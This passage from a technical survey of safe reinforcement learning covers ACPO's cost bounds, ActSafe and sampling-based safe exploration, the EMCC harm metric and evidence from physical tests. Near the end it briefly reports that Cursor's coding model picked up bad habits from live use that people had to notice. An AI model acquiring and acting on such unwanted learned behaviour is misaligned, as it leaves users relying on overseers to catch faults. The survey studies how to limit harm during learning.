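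$$C^{\pi'}-C^{\pi}=\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A_c^\pi(s,a)$$

The agent can't use this formula directly, because the share of time the new policy will spend in each state is unknown. ACPO uses the old policy's shares, $d_\pi(s)$, instead.

For the two-state machine, suppose the old policy is always slow and the new one is always fast. One fast step overheats the machine half the time, so its advantage is 0.5. The old policy spends all its time in Cool, so ACPO predicts an average cost of 0.5, while the true value is 1/3. The prediction can also be too low. If the machine stayed Hot for as long as the agent kept running it fast, the prediction would still be 0.5, but the true average cost would be 1. The old data contain no Hot steps, so the agent can't detect this error from them.

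The error is small if the two policies are similar and the system quickly forgets its starting state. Agnihotri and colleagues proved that it is at most

$$2\,\sigma\,\max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_c^\pi(s,a)\Big|\cdot D(\pi',\pi),$$

where $D$ is the average difference between the action probabilities of the two policies. The factor $\sigma$ depends on the policy that forgets its starting state most slowly, and becomes infinite if some policy never does. The theorem therefore assumes an ergodic MDP. The corresponding bound for discounted problems contains $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it becomes useless as the discount factor approaches 1. A similar bound applies to the reward.

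At each update, ACPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions. The predicted average cost must be within the limit, and the new policy must differ from the old one by no more than a small step size $\eta$. Even with exact estimates, the new policy may exceed the limit by up to

$$\nu\sqrt{2(\eta+v^2)},$$

where $v$ is the amount by which the old policy exceeds the limit, and $\nu$ is $\sigma$ times the largest average advantage in any state, both computed for the new policy. The experiments used a step size of 0.0001. If the old policy is within the limit, the excess is then at most 0.014 for $\nu=1$ and 0.14 for $\nu=10$. ACPO thus limits how far over the limit a policy may be, but does not guarantee that every policy is safe.

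When no small change brings the predicted cost within the limit, ACPO takes a recovery step, which combines a change that lowers the cost with a change that lowers the reward. Lowering the reward helps if an agent that earns less also tends to do less harm, as in the test tasks. This is also true of the machine, which earns less and stays cooler when it runs slowly, but it may not be true elsewhere. A weight of 0.75 on lowering the cost was among the best settings.

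Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on simulated tasks with up to 96 state variables. They compared it with algorithms designed for discounted reward, using a discount factor of 0.999 for those algorithms. When a simple agent gathered objects, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than that of CPO, which its design is partly based on, and 36.1% higher than that of PCPO, a variant of CPO. When a four-legged robot did the gathering, ACPO's average reward was 41.1% higher than CPO's and 61.5% higher than PCPO's. ACPO kept its cost close to the limit on the gathering tasks, but exceeded the limit more often on the two tasks with the most complicated states.

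These figures show how each policy performed when the researchers tested it from fresh starts during training. They do not measure the total harm done during learning. ACPO also begins with a random policy, so nothing keeps the first steps safe. Agnihotri writes in a later thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), that satisfying safety constraints while learning "remains largely unresolved".

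### ActSafe: optimistic exploration among safe policies

*ActSafe* (Yarden As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep the agent safe in every episode. It assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy and knows the reward and cost functions, and that the unknown dynamics are smooth enough to model with a Gaussian process and have a known bound on their norm.

The algorithm has two stages. In the first, it considers only policies whose expected cost would be within the limit under the worst plausible model. Among these, it ignores reward and picks the one that could visit the most uncertain states under the most favourable model. The new data rule out some of the harmful possibilities, so more policies pass the safety test. In the second stage, the algorithm maximises reward among the policies that pass.

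An agent that pursues reward from the start might never find the best policy. Suppose a robot knows one safe route, and a much shorter one runs through an unfamiliar corridor. If the worst plausible model predicts a collision in the corridor, the robot has to stay out. It can learn more about its steering on the known route, but it has no reason to unless it values information for its own sake.

With high probability, every policy that ActSafe uses has an expected cost within the limit. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one it could reach by extending its safe set. The required number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of their length, so the guarantee can't be carried over to an unbroken run by treating it as one very long episode. Each episode also begins with a reset, so a trap in one episode has no effect on the next.

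ActSafe, using Gaussian processes, explored a pendulum and a cart with a pole in simulation for ten episodes each and incurred no safety cost. A version that used only its model's average predictions was unsafe, and so was an algorithm that explored without regard to safety. Both earned more reward than ActSafe in the end.

A second version of ActSafe uses neural networks, and its only input is camera images of simulated robots. It can't start safely because the networks begin with random weights, so As and colleagues gave every algorithm a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which harm didn't count. They describe the warm-up as data collection in a controlled setting, and it supplied less than 5% of the data. At ten steps per second, a physical robot would need more than five hours in such a setting. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the safety limits much less than the other algorithms and earned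 slightly less reward than the best of them.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst plausible model with a random sample of models and requires a policy to be safe in all of them. The agent maximises reward from the start, and changes its plan only if it would learn too little by following it. The proof requires a sample large enough that at least one model is close to the truth. For a system with four state variables and a norm bound of 2, this takes at least 9,000 models for 95% confidence. With a norm bound of 3, it takes about 200 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, so the safety of the practical version is supported by experiments and not by the proof.

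### What the cost rate hides

To compare learners, researchers need to measure the harm done during training. Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated tasks, reports the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Unlike a test of the final policy, this rate includes the costs incurred while learning. Subtracting the limit on average cost from the rate and multiplying the result by the number of steps gives the violation used in earlier sections.

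In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that cost totals treat rare, severe harm and frequent, mild harm as equal. For example, two agents might each do harm in 50 out of 1,000 steps, one by briefly touching the edge of a forbidden zone 50 times and the other by staying inside it for 50 steps in a row. Both have a cost rate of 0.05, but Eckel and colleagues consider the long stay more dangerous and less informative, because an agent learns more about where the zone begins by staying near its edge.

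They propose a measure called "expected maximum consecutive cost steps" (EMCC). It is the length of the longest unbroken series of harmful steps in an episode, divided by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over the worst tenth of batches, separately for the first, middle and last third of training. In the example, if each run is one episode, the first agent scores 0.001 and the second 0.05.

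To test the measure, they built a simple simulated task in which an agent must get as close as possible to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the limit on total cost is 5. The table shows results for five standard algorithms on the hardest level, averaged over three runs.

| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in last third | Cost per episode after training |
|---|---|---|---|
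| TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.19 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

CPO, SAC-LB and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but in their worst batches SAC-LB and WCSAC spent at least half an episode in the zone without a break. EMCC can also be misleading, because TRPO-Lag has the best score in the table even though it learned to ignore the zone and go straight through. Crossing takes about nine of the 50 steps, so the score stays near 0.18 however often the agent crosses.

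EMCC also measures how long harm lasts, not how bad each step is, so a fatal crash that takes one step counts as a series of one. Dividing by the length of the run also causes a problem in an unbroken run, because 100 harmful steps in a row score 0.1 after 1,000 steps but 0.0001 after a million. The length of the longest series would be more useful there, together with the cost rate and the number of times a person had to intervene.

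### Tests on physical machines and live systems

Most of the evidence above comes from simulations, and much of it also relies on resets.

| Test | Where | Resets | Harm during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoRL, seven systems | Simulation | None | No limit on harm |
| NeoRL, pole on a cart | Simulation | Whenever the pole fell | Fewer falls than the alternatives |
| ACPO | Simulation | Fresh start for each evaluation | Limit met approximately, less well on two tasks |
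| ActSafe, Gaussian processes | Simulation | After every episode | None |
| ActSafe, camera images | Simulation | After every episode | Low, after an unpenalised warm-up |
| Vignola and colleagues | Simulation and physical robot | After every episode | Reported as safe |

Vignola and colleagues provide the most direct physical evidence in this group, reporting that their agent explored safely and efficiently both in simulation and on a real robot. This shows that the approach can handle real sensors and motors, but not that it works without resets.

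Simpler methods have a longer record on physical systems. According to As and colleagues, algorithms that tune a few settings of a conventional controller, trying only values that are probably safe, have learned quickly and safely on real equipment. These algorithms are hard to extend to more settings, so they cannot train a neural network with thousands of weights.

Some commercial systems learn from live use, including Lyft's matching algorithm and Cursor's coding model. Cursor relied on people to notice bad habits its model had learned, and on a later version to compensate for them, rather than on a guarantee about exploration.

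A short test with no harmful events is also weak evidence of safety. Ten harmless episodes in a row would happen 5% of the time even if 26% of episodes were harmful. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in a thousand is harmful, an engineer would need about 3,000 harmless episodes in a row. This calculation assumes a fixed risk, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Even a long harmless record therefore doesn't establish the risk of its next policy.
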